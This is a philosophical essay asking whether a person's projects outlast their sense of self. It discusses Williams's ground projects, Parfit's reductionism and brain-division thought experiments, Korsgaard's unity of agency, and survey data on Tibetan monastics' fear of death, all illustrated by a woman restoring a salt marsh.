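# Whether a person's projects last longer than their self, and what that means for wanting to survive

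## What does it mean for a person's projects to last longer than the person's self?

One of the oldest questions about personal identity is what makes someone the same person from childhood to old age. A traditional answer is an inner self, perhaps a soul, that stays the same while everything else changes. Some philosophers doubt that such a self exists, that it lasts, or that it would matter much if it did. A few of them look instead to the person's projects, such as bringing up a child, writing the history of a town, or serving a cause. On this view, these projects make someone the same person over time, and they may also explain why anyone wants to go on living.

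A project, in the wide sense used here, is an aim that someone pursues over a long time through many actions. Commitments to people and causes count, as does anything with a plan and a budget.

Suppose that Joan starts to restore a salt marsh at 30. She buys some fields behind a sea wall and breaches the wall to let the tide back in. Salt-tolerant plants spread over the mud and trap silt, the silt raises the ground, and creeks cut through it. Joan wants the place, including its soil, creeks and birds, to become what it was before anyone drained it. If this takes about 150 years, she would have to live to 180 to see it finished.

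The 150 years are an assumption, though not an unreasonable one. Burden, Garbutt and Evans (2019), in *Effect of restoration on saltmarsh carbon accumulation in eastern England*, compared marshes of different ages and modelled how fast a restored one stores carbon. They estimated about one tonne per hectare a year for the first 20 years, then about 0.65 tonnes. At that pace the soil needs roughly a century to hold as much carbon as a natural marsh. *Ecosystem carbon and nitrogen recovery in restored coastal wetlands*, which compares 300 marsh and mangrove sites around the world, gives much shorter times, around 20 years for the plants and 40 for the soil. The example allows 150 years because Joan wants to restore more than carbon.

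### Subject, sense of self, character, project

People use the word "self" for several different things, often without saying which, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* avoids the word. Two of its meanings matter here. The subject is whatever has the experiences, which might be a human animal, a brain or a soul. Philosophers have not agreed on which. The sense of self is the subject's feeling or belief that they are the same person over time, together with their picture of who that person is.

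Whether the subject lasts is a question about numerical identity, that is, whether Joan at 30 and Joan at 70 are one thing or two. In everyday talk, people confuse this with similarity. Friends who call Joan "a different person" since her divorce mean that she has changed a lot, not that someone else has replaced her. To think that she has changed, they must assume that she is still Joan.

A subject can last without having a sense of lasting. The British philosopher Galen Strawson uses himself as an example in *Against Narrativity*. He knows that he has had one long life as a human being, and he remembers parts of it from the inside, such as falling out of a boat with the water rushing up to meet him. But he has no sense that the self now doing the remembering was there. He calls people like this Episodic, and people who naturally feel that they were there in the past and will be there in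 the future Diachronic. Strawson also thinks that the feeling is accurate and that his present self really was not in the boat. Someone who takes the subject to be the whole human being will disagree, and will conclude that the subject lasted and only the feeling is absent.

Illness can disrupt the feeling more severely. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* describes three people with severe amnesia who from time to time feel as if they are waking up and becoming conscious for the first time. The English musician Clive Wearing, who also had amnesia, had the same experience. Two of the three patients found it peculiar, but the third, like Wearing, did not question it. The people treating them still regard each one as the same patient after every episode.

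It is harder to imagine the sense of self continuing without the subject, since somebody has to have it. But that person can be wrong about their past. A man who believes he is Napoleon is wrong in this way. For a stranger case, suppose someone destroys Joan in her sleep and leaves an exact copy in her bed. The copy wakes up remembering the sea wall, sure that she has been there all along. On some theories the copy is not Joan, and then Joan's feeling of having lasted has outlived her.

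The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) used "character" to mean the set of desires, concerns and projects that makes someone the particular person they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), much of his work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from these things.

A person's character can change a good deal while the person remains the same subject. A man whom researchers call K.C. suffered a brain injury in a motorcycle accident in 1981 and could no longer re-experience events from his own life. He had been a thrill-seeker and an extrovert, but *Memory as Social Glue* describes him, at 60, as polite, friendly, tranquil and reserved. Personality, as psychologists use the term, is not quite what Williams means by character, but a man who stops seeking thrills has presumably lost some of the desires he lived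 by. K.C. can still say what he used to be like, and he is undoubtedly the same subject who had the accident.

A person can also have a stable character without feeling continuous over time. Strawson's example is the novelist John Updike, who had a powerful memory and a highly consistent character but reported a persistent sensation "that I am just beginning". Someone can also keep a picture of their own character after losing every memory that might support it. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, describes D.B., a 79-year-old who could not recall anything he had ever done after his heart stopped. Klein and colleagues asked him on two occasions how well a list of traits described him, and asked the daughter he lived with to rate him on the same list. His answers were consistent with each other and with how others saw him, and he knew his own traits as well as healthy people of his age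 know theirs.

A project can end while everything else about the person continues. Joan might sell the land at 45 and feel no less herself. If the marsh was one interest among many, her character would barely change. If it was the centre of her life, her character would change a lot, because Williams counts a person's projects as part of their character. A project can also continue after the person is gone. Joan dies at 80, a trust takes over, and the silt keeps building up. Here the meaning of "project" has shifted a little, from one woman's aim to an undertaking that several people can share.

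Could someone with no felt, lasting self keep up a project for decades? Strawson thinks such a life, which he calls Episodic, is as open to friendship, love and loyalty as any other, and that the past can shape people without their looking back at it. Years of practice can shape a musician's playing even if the musician remembers none of it. Joan could know how to read a mudflat in much the same way. Taylor (2024) disagrees in *Spectator to One's Own Life*, arguing that a life like the one Strawson describes would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack the capacity for integrity.

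Taylor is right that Strawson's evidence is thin, since it consists of one man's introspection and a list of writers he suspects are like him. But even if Taylor is also right that people need a sense of a lasting self to stay committed to their projects, that would mean that one depends on the other, not that they are the same thing. We could still ask which of them changes more.

So "her project outlasted her self" can describe two different situations. In one, Joan at 70 feels little connection with the young woman who breached the wall but is still working on the marsh. In the other, Joan is dead and the marsh is still filling in.

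### Two kinds of desire

Williams also distinguished two kinds of desire, and the difference matters a great deal for the question of why anyone should want to survive.

Joan wants an old age without pain. This desire is conditional because it assumes that she will have an old age. If she died tonight, the desire would lapse, and it gives her no reason to avoid dying tonight, since she would feel no pain if she were dead. Joan also wants to restore the marsh. This desire is categorical because it does not assume that she will be alive. Her death tonight would defeat it, so it can be a reason for her to stay alive. A person with only conditional desires could have firm views on how the next ten years should go but no reason to want to live through them.

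The line is not always sharp, and a desire can cross it over time. At 30, Joan gets out of bed because of the marsh. By 65, she may go down to the creek because she is still alive and that is what she does in the mornings.

When a categorical desire is deep enough, its object is what Williams called a ground project, which gives a person a reason to go on living at all. On Williams's account, as Piper sets it out in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project gives the person's life meaning and provides "the motive force that propels him into the future". It may conflict radically with morality, but it need not be selfish. It can be altruistic, demand self-sacrifice, or be an involvement with one other person. On this account, having a character means having such projects.

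A ground project that demands sacrifice can therefore give someone a reason to live and, with bad luck, a reason to die. A second complication is that Joan's reason to stay alive depends on exactly what she wants. If she wants the marsh to recover, no matter who restores it, her death tonight need not defeat that desire, and her reason to stay alive is only as strong as the need for her help. If she wants to restore it herself, or to see it whole, nobody else can satisfy the desire for her. Many people with a cause would find it hard to say which they want. Williams doubted that categorical desires could sustain anyone for ever, and argued from a play about a woman named Elina Makropulos that an endless life would become unbearable.

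### Three claims that people run together

Someone who holds that projects outlast the self may have any of these in mind:

- (a) People's goals change less over the years than their sense of self does.
- (b) Projects are what make someone one and the same person over time.
- (c) The continuing of a person's projects is what matters in survival.

Claim (a) is about how people actually develop, and psychologists can test it by questioning the same people years apart. Claim (b) is a view about numerical identity. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who ties the unity of a person to action, holds a similar view. Claim (c) is about what people have reason to care about, and it belongs to a debate in which the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that numerical identity is not what matters.

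According to *Persons in Prospect*, Parfit used the phrase "what matters in survival" for several different questions. One is why a person should have an interest in surviving. Another is why a person should feel a special concern for the self who will survive. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal identity helps to separate them. Surgeons are about to put one person's brain into another person's head, and the patient who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of the two pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, which of them has a reason to pay? That question is about special concern, and it is hard to see what a salt marsh has to do with it, since Joan would dread the pain whether or not she had given up the marsh. But the marsh is an obvious part of why she should want to be around in 40 years. Claim (c) is much more plausible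 as an answer to the question about wanting to survive, and it is best read that way.

None of the three claims entails another. Suppose a long survey finds that people's goals are far steadier than their self-image. That would not show what makes them the people they are. Fingerprints are steadier still, and Joan could lose all her fingers and go on existing. To compare Joan's answers at 30 and at 70, researchers must already know that both came from the same woman, which is the fact (b) is meant to explain. They establish it from her name and date of birth, not from her projects.

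Claim (b) could be true of people whose goals don't last long. If a chain of overlapping projects is enough to make someone one person over time, she could replace all her goals within ten years, a few at a time, and remain the same person while holding on to a fixed idea of who she is. Then (b) would be true and (a) false.

Steadiness is no guide to value either. A grudge can outlast nearly everything else about a person, but few people would want extra decades for the sake of one. (c) also doesn't require goals to be steady. But it would be grim news if they weren't, because people would tend to lose what they had most reason to want from the future.

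Neither (b) nor (c) implies the other, though they look the most alike of the claims. Getting from (b) to (c) requires the further premise that numerical identity is what matters in survival, which Parfit rejected. A person might accept that projects make Joan one woman over time and still think that what she should want from the future is pleasant company and good food. One can also accept (c) without (b). If what matters is that the marsh continues, then a neighbour's daughter who takes it over when Joan dies gives Joan much of what she wanted from surviving, even though the daughter is not Joan.

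At 70, Joan has been working on the marsh for 40 years. At the rates Burden and colleagues estimated, its soil now holds about half as much carbon as a natural marsh's. She started because of the birds but now talks mostly about floods. She has abandoned her first plan for the creeks, and her early notebooks embarrass her. Is this still the project she began at 30, or a second one on the same site? She cannot finish it in an ordinary lifetime, and some younger people from the village have begun to help. If they finish it, will they have completed her project or replaced it with their own? And if someone offered Joan the remaining 110 years in good health, should she want them for the sake of the marsh, when others could do the work?

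## Is the self as continuous as it feels?

Joan at 70 has little in common with the young woman who breached the sea wall, but she would say without hesitation that she was that woman. She would probably add that this can't be a matter of degree, because either she stood on that wall or somebody else did. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that most people believe their own identity is all-or-nothing in this way, even if they have never put it into words, and that they are wrong.

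Parfit brought the belief out with a science-fiction story. A scanner on Earth destroys a man's brain and body while recording them, and a machine on Mars builds an exact copy out of new matter. Some readers take this for a fast way to travel, while others think that the man dies and someone exactly like him steps out on Mars. Parfit then changed the story so that the scanner spares the man but damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live. The copy loves the man's wife and promises to care for his children. He will also finish the book the man is writing, and can do so just as well because he has the drafts and all the man's intentions. Parfit thought that having such a copy was about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would call it a small comfort to someone who is about to die.

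### Persons, nations and clubs

Parfit was a reductionist about persons. He held that a person's continued existence consists in more particular facts: a brain and body continue to exist, and thoughts, experiences and deeds follow one another and are linked in certain ways. In principle, someone could list all these facts without mentioning the person. Non-reductionists think such a list would leave something out. On the best-known version of their view, it would leave out a soul or ego, a purely mental thing that has the experiences and either continues or stops.

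Reductionists accept that people exist. The Scottish philosopher David Hume compared the soul to a republic, and Parfit adopted the comparison. France exists, but it is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Or suppose that a club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start one with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't settle whether it is the same club and the members have no view, the question has no answer, even if we know everything that happened. Parfit called such questions empty, and he thought "Am I about to die?" could be one of them.

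One of Derek Parfit's reasons for rejecting the idea of a lasting ego is that nobody can learn from their own experience that they have one. John Locke and Immanuel Kant had both pointed out that a series of egos might pass memories from one to the next without anyone noticing. Parfit's story of a man copied to Mars shows how this could happen. Just before he presses the button, the man thinks "Snow is falling". The copy wakes up seeming to remember that thought, and thinks "So it must be cold". It seems to the copy that he had both thoughts, but he had only the second. So someone can feel that they were there all along whether or not they were. This doesn't show that the feeling is wrong in ordinary life, but it does mean that the feeling is evidence only of the links between one thought and the next.

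Parfit allowed that good evidence of reincarnation, for example, would have supported the belief in egos. But he found none, and he found much evidence that memory and character depend on the brain, which can be damaged by degrees.

Parfit's argument against the all-or-nothing belief uses a long row of imaginary operations. At one end, surgeons do nothing to Joan. At the other, they replace all her cells and change every memory and trait, so the person who wakes up has no connection with her. Each operation along the row replaces a few more cells and makes one more small psychological change. If the person who wakes up must always be either Joan or someone else, then somewhere in the row Joan survives one operation but not the next, though the two differ by only a few cells and one small psychological change. Someone who believes in egos can accept this and say that the ego departs at a point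 nobody could ever discover. Parfit thought it less implausible that, in the middle of the row, the question of whether the person is Joan is empty.

### Connectedness and continuity

If there is no ego, what holds a life together? Locke's answer was memory, which can't be quite right, since people forget most of what they have done. For Parfit, remembering an experience is one kind of direct psychological connection, and others include carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. He gave memory no special place among these, and wrote that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character.

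He defined two relations in terms of these connections:

- Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct connections. There may be several thousand of them or only one.
- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Connectedness is strong when there are enough direct connections from one day to the next. Parfit thought that nobody could define "enough" exactly, but that a person would have enough if, over any one day, they had at least half as many direct connections as almost everybody has in real life.

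Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person usually has 2,000 direct links to herself the day before. Then 1,000 are enough for continuity from one day to the next. Joan today has about 2,000 links with Joan yesterday, who had about 2,000 with Joan the day before, and so on back through 40 years. This chain makes Joan at 70 fully continuous with the woman on the sea wall, even though the two might share only 50 direct links.

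Identity can't consist in strong connectedness, because identity is transitive, meaning that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, as Joan's 50 links show. Continuity is transitive, so a psychological theory of identity has to use that instead. Parfit added that the continuity must have the right kind of cause, and that no other person may be continuous with the original in the same way.

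Parfit thought that continuity with any cause, even a scanner on Earth and a machine on Mars, was as good as continuity with its ordinary cause. Similarly, if an artificial eye gave a blind man visual experiences just like the ones he used to have, and they depended reliably on what was in front of him, this would be as good as seeing, even if some people refused to call it that.

Joan is still carrying out the intention she formed for the marsh at 30, so it is one of the 50 links, and her love of the place may add a few more. But counting links makes a project look minor, because the intention that has organised 40 years of her life counts the same as a memory of one particular breakfast. Anyone who believes that projects hold a life together will want to consider how much each connection matters, as well as how many there are.

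### One person becomes two

Parfit's most famous argument is about what happens when a person divides. He made himself the patient, but Joan will do. The argument builds up in steps:

1. Some people have survived a stroke or injury that put one hemisphere of the brain out of action. So a person can survive with half a brain.
2. If surgeons moved Joan's whole brain into the healthy body of her identical twin, Joan would survive. Someone who receives a new heart is the survivor and not the dead donor, and Parfit regarded a whole new body as the limiting case of this.
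3. So Joan would survive if surgeons moved one hemisphere and destroyed the other.
4. Now suppose that Joan is one of triplets, that her body is failing, and that both her sisters have fatal brain injuries. Surgeons put one of her hemispheres into each sister's body. Two women wake up. Each believes that she is Joan, and each has Joan's memories, character and plans for the creeks.

If both transplants succeed, Joan can hardly be both women. They could live at opposite ends of the Earth, or meet years later over a game of tennis and fail to recognise each other. She can't be just one of them either, because neither is a better candidate than the other. If she is neither, she seems to have died. But she would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure.

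Parfit's solution was to stop looking for a hidden fact. The French Socialist Party split into two in 1881, and a historian can know exactly what happened without deciding whether the old party ceased to exist. The best description of Joan's case is that she is neither of the women, since one person can't be two, but that gives her no reason to dread the operation. Parfit compared someone who did dread it to a person who regards taking a drug that would double his years of life as death, the only difference being that Joan's extra years run side by side.

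He put the point as a formula:

PI = R + U

Parfit analysed personal identity as relation R plus uniqueness. R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Uniqueness means that R holds between the person now and only one person in the future. When Joan divides, she has R with each of the two women, but uniqueness fails. Whether it fails for one of the women depends entirely on how the other transplant goes. Parfit argued that the value to Joan of her relation to a future woman must depend mostly on the relation itself, not on how the other transplant goes. So uniqueness can make only a small difference, and nearly all the value of identity comes from R, which is what he meant by saying that identity is not what matters.

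He conceded that probably nobody will ever perform the operation, because surgeons couldn't divide the lower brain without impairing it. But he thought the one feature that might have been impossible in principle, a single consciousness dividing into two streams, had already occurred in patients whose hemispheres had been disconnected.

The argument depends on the judgement that dividing would not be much like dying. Someone who doesn't share it can accept reductionism and still think that Joan has lost everything. *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* also denies that the unimportance of identity follows from reductionism. It argues that the conclusion depends instead on a very generous view of which material things exist, a view Parfit never stated.

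An older objection is that psychological links already assume identity, because a person can remember only her own experiences and intend only her own actions. Parfit answered by defining wider concepts that drop this assumption. If surgeons gave a woman copies of a man's memory traces, she might seem to remember lightning over a church in Venice, which he saw and she didn't. This would be a quasi-memory. There could also be quasi-intentions. Before her operation, Joan could decide that one of the resulting women will look after the sea wall and the other will dig creeks. Each would wake up intending to do her part and would do it unless she changed her mind, as Joan might have done.

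Quasi-intentions allow a project to pass to someone who isn't identical with the person who began it. Parfit anticipated the complaint that if a man's ambition is to be a successful novelist himself, it doesn't help him for someone else to become one. He replied that this assumes there is a real fact about whether the man will be one of the resulting people, when there are only different ways of describing what happens. If Parfit is right, Joan, who wants to restore the marsh herself, should be nearly as pleased for one of the two women to do it. The reply doesn't apply to the neighbour's daughter, who may have Joan's notebooks but lacks her memories, character and intentions.

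### How much the distant future matters

Because connectedness fades, Joan is much more closely related to herself at 71 than she would be to herself at 180. Parfit imagined people whose bodies last for ever, but whose memories, plans and traits persist for only about 500 years. Each life is continuous throughout, so in a sense they are immortal. But when one of them says "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", listeners can't assume that she remembers it or still has any of the aims she had then. Parfit suggested that such people would do better to talk about their past selves, and that this is often natural in ordinary lives too. He warned against taking this way of talking too literally, since it is like dividing the history of one country into Medieval and Tudor England.

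Parfit thought an unbroken chain of psychological continuity is not all that matters. A woman could stop loving everyone she now loves, and replace all her aims, without any break in continuity. Most people would deeply regret that, because they want their lives to have some overall unity, which requires connectedness.

One of Parfit's examples comes close to Williams's ground projects. He imagined that two people could fuse into one, with equally strong conflicting traits cancelling out. He supposed that only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner gave his life meaning, and that he was about to fuse with a Conservative who hated Wagner. The result would be a tone-deaf floating voter, and Parfit thought that for him this might be nearly as bad as death. But if the fusion removed only features that he disliked, he might prefer it to ordinary survival. So a future person's value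 to Joan depends on which connections there are between them as well as how many, and the things that give her life meaning count for a great deal.

A bleaker reading of reductionism is that if there is no ego, perhaps nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about their own future. Parfit called this the Extreme Claim. The Moderate Claim is that R does give people such a reason. Parfit found both defensible and had no argument that refuted either. Everybody cares about their own future, but that doesn't show the concern is justified, because evolution would have produced it either way. Korsgaard has a different reply, which starts from what a person needs in order to act. A sceptic might also wonder why projects should fare any better than persons and clubs under this kind of analysis.

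### Does the change of view console?

Parfit wrote that when he believed personal identity was a deep further fact, his life seemed like a glass tunnel, through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he gave up that belief, the walls disappeared, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. He still expected his death to break the direct links between his present experiences and any later ones, such as memories and the carrying out of intentions. But other links would remain, including other people's memories of him and his influence on what some of them thought and did. He thought being dead involved nothing more than this, and wrote, "Now that I have seen this, my death seems to me less bad."

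He expected always to doubt it at some level, and compared himself to a man looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, who knows that he is safe but is still afraid. He also still cared about himself, and would be greatly distressed to learn that he would later be in great pain.

Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, distinguishes rational consolation, the claim that philosophical analysis makes it rational to care less about death, from psychological consolation, the claim that philosophical reflection will actually lead people to care less. A sound argument could leave everyone as frightened as before, and a false story about heaven could calm people. Wilkinson reads Parfit as offering both kinds of consolation.

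*Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* (Hidalgo, 2024) describes Mark Johnston's objection to Parfit's argument that personal identity doesn't matter. On Johnston's reading, Parfit argues that personal identity consists in other facts, and that when one fact consists in others, only those others can matter. Johnston replied that if everything consists in facts about particles, which don't matter in themselves, the second premise would imply that nothing matters. He thought this absurd and so rejected the premise. A painting can be valuable in its own right even though its paint and canvas are not, and Johnston thought the same was true of personal identity.

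Parfit answered in the 1990s and again in *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007) by narrowing the premise to cases where the relation between the two levels is purely conceptual. Someone who knows that there is a small group of trees on a hill learns nothing new about the hill from hearing that there is a copse there. Parfit thought that identity was related to psychological and physical continuity in the same way. But someone could know everything about the particles in a man's body and still have a great deal to learn about him, so his life can matter even though the particles don't.

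Johnston replied that reductionism isn't a conceptual truth. Parfit himself had said that evidence of reincarnation could have counted against it, whereas we don't need evidence to know that a copse is a small group of trees. Hidalgo thinks that Parfit has no adequate reply, and defends a more radical reductionism, drawn from Buddhist philosophy, that is meant to escape the objection. Johnston seems to have the stronger argument here, but he refutes only a general principle about what can matter. The judgement that dividing is not like dying doesn't depend on that principle, so he needs a separate answer to it.

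The consolation is open to other doubts. Hummel (2019), in *Survival by Redescription*, points out that death could be bad even if its components aren't, and suspects that a new description of death changes only the words. Wilkinson notes that the view might even make things worse, because if a life is a succession of selves, a person faces many deaths instead of one. The consolation may also address the wrong fear. Joan might come to care less that dying today would make her miss what would have happened in 40 years. But she is as closely connected as ever to the woman who will wake up tomorrow, and may be just as afraid of missing tomorrow.

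### Monks who deny the self

Researchers can test whether the consolation works psychologically, and Buddhism is a natural place to do so. Buddhist philosophers also deny that there is a lasting self, and argue that people fear death because of the illusion that there is one. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) expected that those who reject the self most firmly would fear death least and be the most generous.

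They surveyed Tibetan monks and nuns in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, most of them Christian or non-religious. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions. Group sizes varied between questionnaires, with 520 people in the part about the self and 1,585 in the part about fear of death.

To measure connectedness, the researchers asked people to consider their personality, beliefs, values, ambitions, life goals and ideals, among other things, and rate how much they would be the same person in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also asked whether people had a core self that stays the same throughout life, and whether they faced death by reminding themselves that no self stays the same.

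Participants then completed a 31-item scale measuring fear of death. Four of the items are about self-annihilation, such as whether dying in a year is frightening "because of the loss and destruction of the self". Finally, participants imagined that they and a stranger had the same disease and six months to live, and that there was one dose of medicine, which would give the participant six more months. The researchers asked who should have the dose if it would give the stranger one extra month, then two, and so on up to more than five years.

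| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100, average) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Use the no-self doctrine to face death | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would never give the stranger the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
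| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | Christian 0%, non-religious 9% | Christian 3.11, non-religious 3.33 | Christian 25.7%, non-religious 31.2% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | not asked | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | not asked |

The monastics denied the self much more firmly than anyone else, and almost all said they used the doctrine to face death. But they were also by far the most afraid of self-annihilation. Nearly three-quarters would have kept a medicine that gave them six more months of life, even if it would have given a stranger more than five years.

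The monastics scored about the same as most of the other groups on the full fear-of-death scale, so only one particular fear stands out. The study also compared different people at one time, so it can't show what happens when someone changes their mind about the self, as Parfit said he had.

It also isn't obvious what the 6.1 measures. Every monastic answered zero for five years ahead, although the question mentions ambitions, life goals and ideals. Someone training as a monk presumably expects still to want to be one in five years. The zeros therefore look more like doctrine than forecasts, and they are poor evidence about how long a monk's projects last.

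The fear score might also be the result of people misreading the form. On it, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the numbers afterwards. If most of the monastics read the scale backwards, their true average would be about 2.26, almost exactly what the scholars thought ideal. There is no direct evidence that they did, and the choice about the medicine, which didn't use this scale, also suggests that they cared a great deal about their own survival.

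Nichols and colleagues have a more interesting explanation. They think the monastics sincerely reject the self but go on feeling that they have one. Anyone who remembers an experience from the inside, or imagines a future one, has the sense of being the person in it, whatever they believe about selves. They cite the autobiography of Milarepa, a revered Tibetan yogi, who describes his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones. Nothing in the passage suggests he thought it had happened to someone else. The doctrine may still remove the belief that the self continues from one life to the next. Death would then end the only self a monk still feels he has, whereas a Christian or a Hindu expects a soul to survive.

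If this is right, the feeling of being one continuous person is much harder to change than any theory about it. Parfit's skyscraper example suggests he would not have been surprised. But the explanation came after the results, and the study didn't test it. Wilkinson's rival explanation is that monks who regularly meditate on dying think about death more than other people do.

### Would more meditation help?

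None of the monastics in the study was a long-term meditator. Buddhist philosophers distinguish the belief in a self that people learn from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate grasping at a self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. So a Buddhist could say that the study tested the wrong people. Wilkinson called for a replication in other groups. No direct one seems to have appeared by late 2026, but several studies have approached the question in other ways.

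Dor-Ziderman, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Training the embodied self in its impermanence*, recorded experienced meditators' brain activity as they saw their own face or a stranger's, paired with a word that was either about death or merely negative. The brain normally reacts about a quarter of a second after an image that breaks the expected pattern. In ordinary people this reaction was missing when their own face came with a word about death, which the researchers interpret as a built-in expectation that death happens to others. The meditators' brains responded in a way that the researchers interpret as acceptance. However, a brain response is only indirect evidence of an attitude, and people who are already calm about death may be more likely to keep meditating.

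The same test gave a different result for 50 long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. Many people say that psychedelics make them less afraid of death, but these users still showed the usual pattern, as the title of *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* indicates. What people say about their fear can evidently differ from how their brains respond, as Parfit's account of his doubts suggests.

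Shorter training may also lower the fear of death that people report. *Embracing change* cites as evidence a randomised trial of brief mindfulness exercises, *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022). However, someone could benefit from such exercises without having any view about the self.

Experienced meditators may not be getting their calm from the no-self doctrine either. For *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life* (2026), Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 of them about death. The most common view, held by 40%, was that consciousness persists after the body dies, which is nearly the opposite of what Parfit found consoling. Many based this view on having experienced, in meditation, an awareness that seemed non-physical and lasting.

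## Can projects be what makes someone one person over time?

When Parfit counts psychological links, he gives Joan's 40-year intention to restore the marsh the same weight as her memory of one breakfast. Another tradition starts from the intention. In its strongest form it amounts to claim (b), that Joan at 30 and Joan at 70 are one person because a single project connects them.

### A life lived according to a plan

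The American philosopher Josiah Royce gave an early version of this view in *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), where he defined a person, or individual self, as "a human life lived according to a plan". He thought that someone who lived without any plan would be an organism psychologists could study, but would have no personality. He doubted that people could discover their plan by looking inward, because they would find only conflicting impulses. In his view, they get a plan by being loyal to a cause, which always involves other people, as a family or a country does.

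This is an account of what kind of thing a self is, and it doesn't obviously settle whether the woman on the sea wall and the woman of 70 are one self or two. It also seems to allow for degrees, since Joan could plan half her life and drift through the rest, but numerical identity doesn't come in degrees.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, borrowed Royce's phrase in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to define a person's good. Roughly, Joan's good is to carry out the plan of life she would choose if she knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. At 30, her plan might contain little more than a marsh, some children and a house near the sea, with the details to come later. Pawlett-Howell's *Justice, Agency, and the Good* (2024) explains that Rawls also relied on plans in his political theory. He thought a just society could be stable because people can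 make justice part of their own good, which their plan defines.

Rawls did not use plans to explain what makes someone the same person over time. He advised people to see themselves as one continuing being and to weigh their later years fairly, advice that only someone who already persists over time can take. In a reply to Parfit, his student Christine Korsgaard moved the idea back toward Royce's view.

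### One body to act with

Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) begins by granting Parfit a good deal. Perhaps no deep fact makes Joan today the same subject of experiences as the woman who will wake up in her body in ten years. Korsgaard argues that Joan still has practical reasons to regard that woman as the same agent, meaning the same one who decides and acts. The argument goes like this:

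1. Take a single moment. Joan is cold, her foot is tapping, and she has noticed a leak in the sea wall. She wants to repair it and she also wants to go home. If no ego underlies all this, something else must make it the state of one person.
2. Joan must act, and she has only one body to act with. If the two halves of her brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to her limbs, she would achieve nothing until they came to terms. This has nearly happened. One patient, after surgeons had cut the main connection between his hemispheres, reached for his wife with one arm to hug her and tried to shove her off with the other.
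3. When Joan decides about the leak, she doesn't wait to see which desire wins. She looks for reasons, as if something over and above her desires were choosing between them. Korsgaard thinks this requires no separate entity. It requires only that Joan treat some principle or way of choosing as her own.
4. So far this covers one moment. Joan's body lasts, but that isn't enough to make her one agent over time, since it could house a long series of agents, each acting as a unit for a moment. What people choose to do rules this out. Careers, friendships and marshes take years, and people think of them as connected parts of one life.
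5. Joan therefore can't say what she wants now without referring to later. Someone who is restoring a marsh is someone whose work lies partly in the future, so she has to identify with that future in order to be what she already is.

Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." People usually suppose the reverse, that someone leads one life because she is one person.

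This also gives Korsgaard a reply to the Extreme Claim, that without an ego nobody has a reason to be specially concerned about their own future. Anyone who asks why Joan now should care about Joan later assumes that Joan now has interests that belong to the present alone. Korsgaard thinks agents have no such interests, since even someone who puts the kettle on assumes that somebody will be there to drink the tea.

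### Nations, states and new bodies

Parfit compared a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state. By "nation" she means a group with a shared history and traditions. A state exists only when the citizens have given themselves a way of settling conflicts, making decisions and planning ahead. It isn't an extra thing beneath the nation, but for practical reasons people have to treat its identity as more definite. For example, a creditor needs to know which state owes the money, while historians can leave it vague when the English became a nation.

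Korsgaard thinks people who share a territory need to form a state, and the psychological functions that share a body have an even more pressing need to form a person. She concludes that the human body is the basic unit of action, though this depends on technology. Her example comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined a society in which everyone over 30 is replicated in new matter once a year, so that nobody ages. He called each sequence of replicas a "series-person". Korsgaard counts it as a person because it could carry out long plans and keep up its relationships. In that society Joan could finish the marsh herself at 180, after about 150 changes of body.

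Williams had discussed another imaginary being, a type of person with several copies alive at once. Korsgaard denies that such a type is a person, since the copies wouldn't necessarily lead a common life. So on her view, someone can remain the same person through a complete change of matter every year, but exact similarity doesn't make copies one person if they lead separate lives.

### Changes that a person makes herself

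Korsgaard's view also gives some psychological connections more weight than others. Parfit counts even the continued existence of a belief as a connection. Korsgaard separates beliefs and desires that persist because nobody has examined them from those that a person has arrived at, decided on or endorsed, and she calls the second kind of connection authorial. Suppose Joan has distrusted lawyers since childhood because her father did, and believes in letting the tide in because she spent years reading and arguing about it. On Korsgaard's view, the belief about the tide is more truly hers and does more to connect her with the woman she was.

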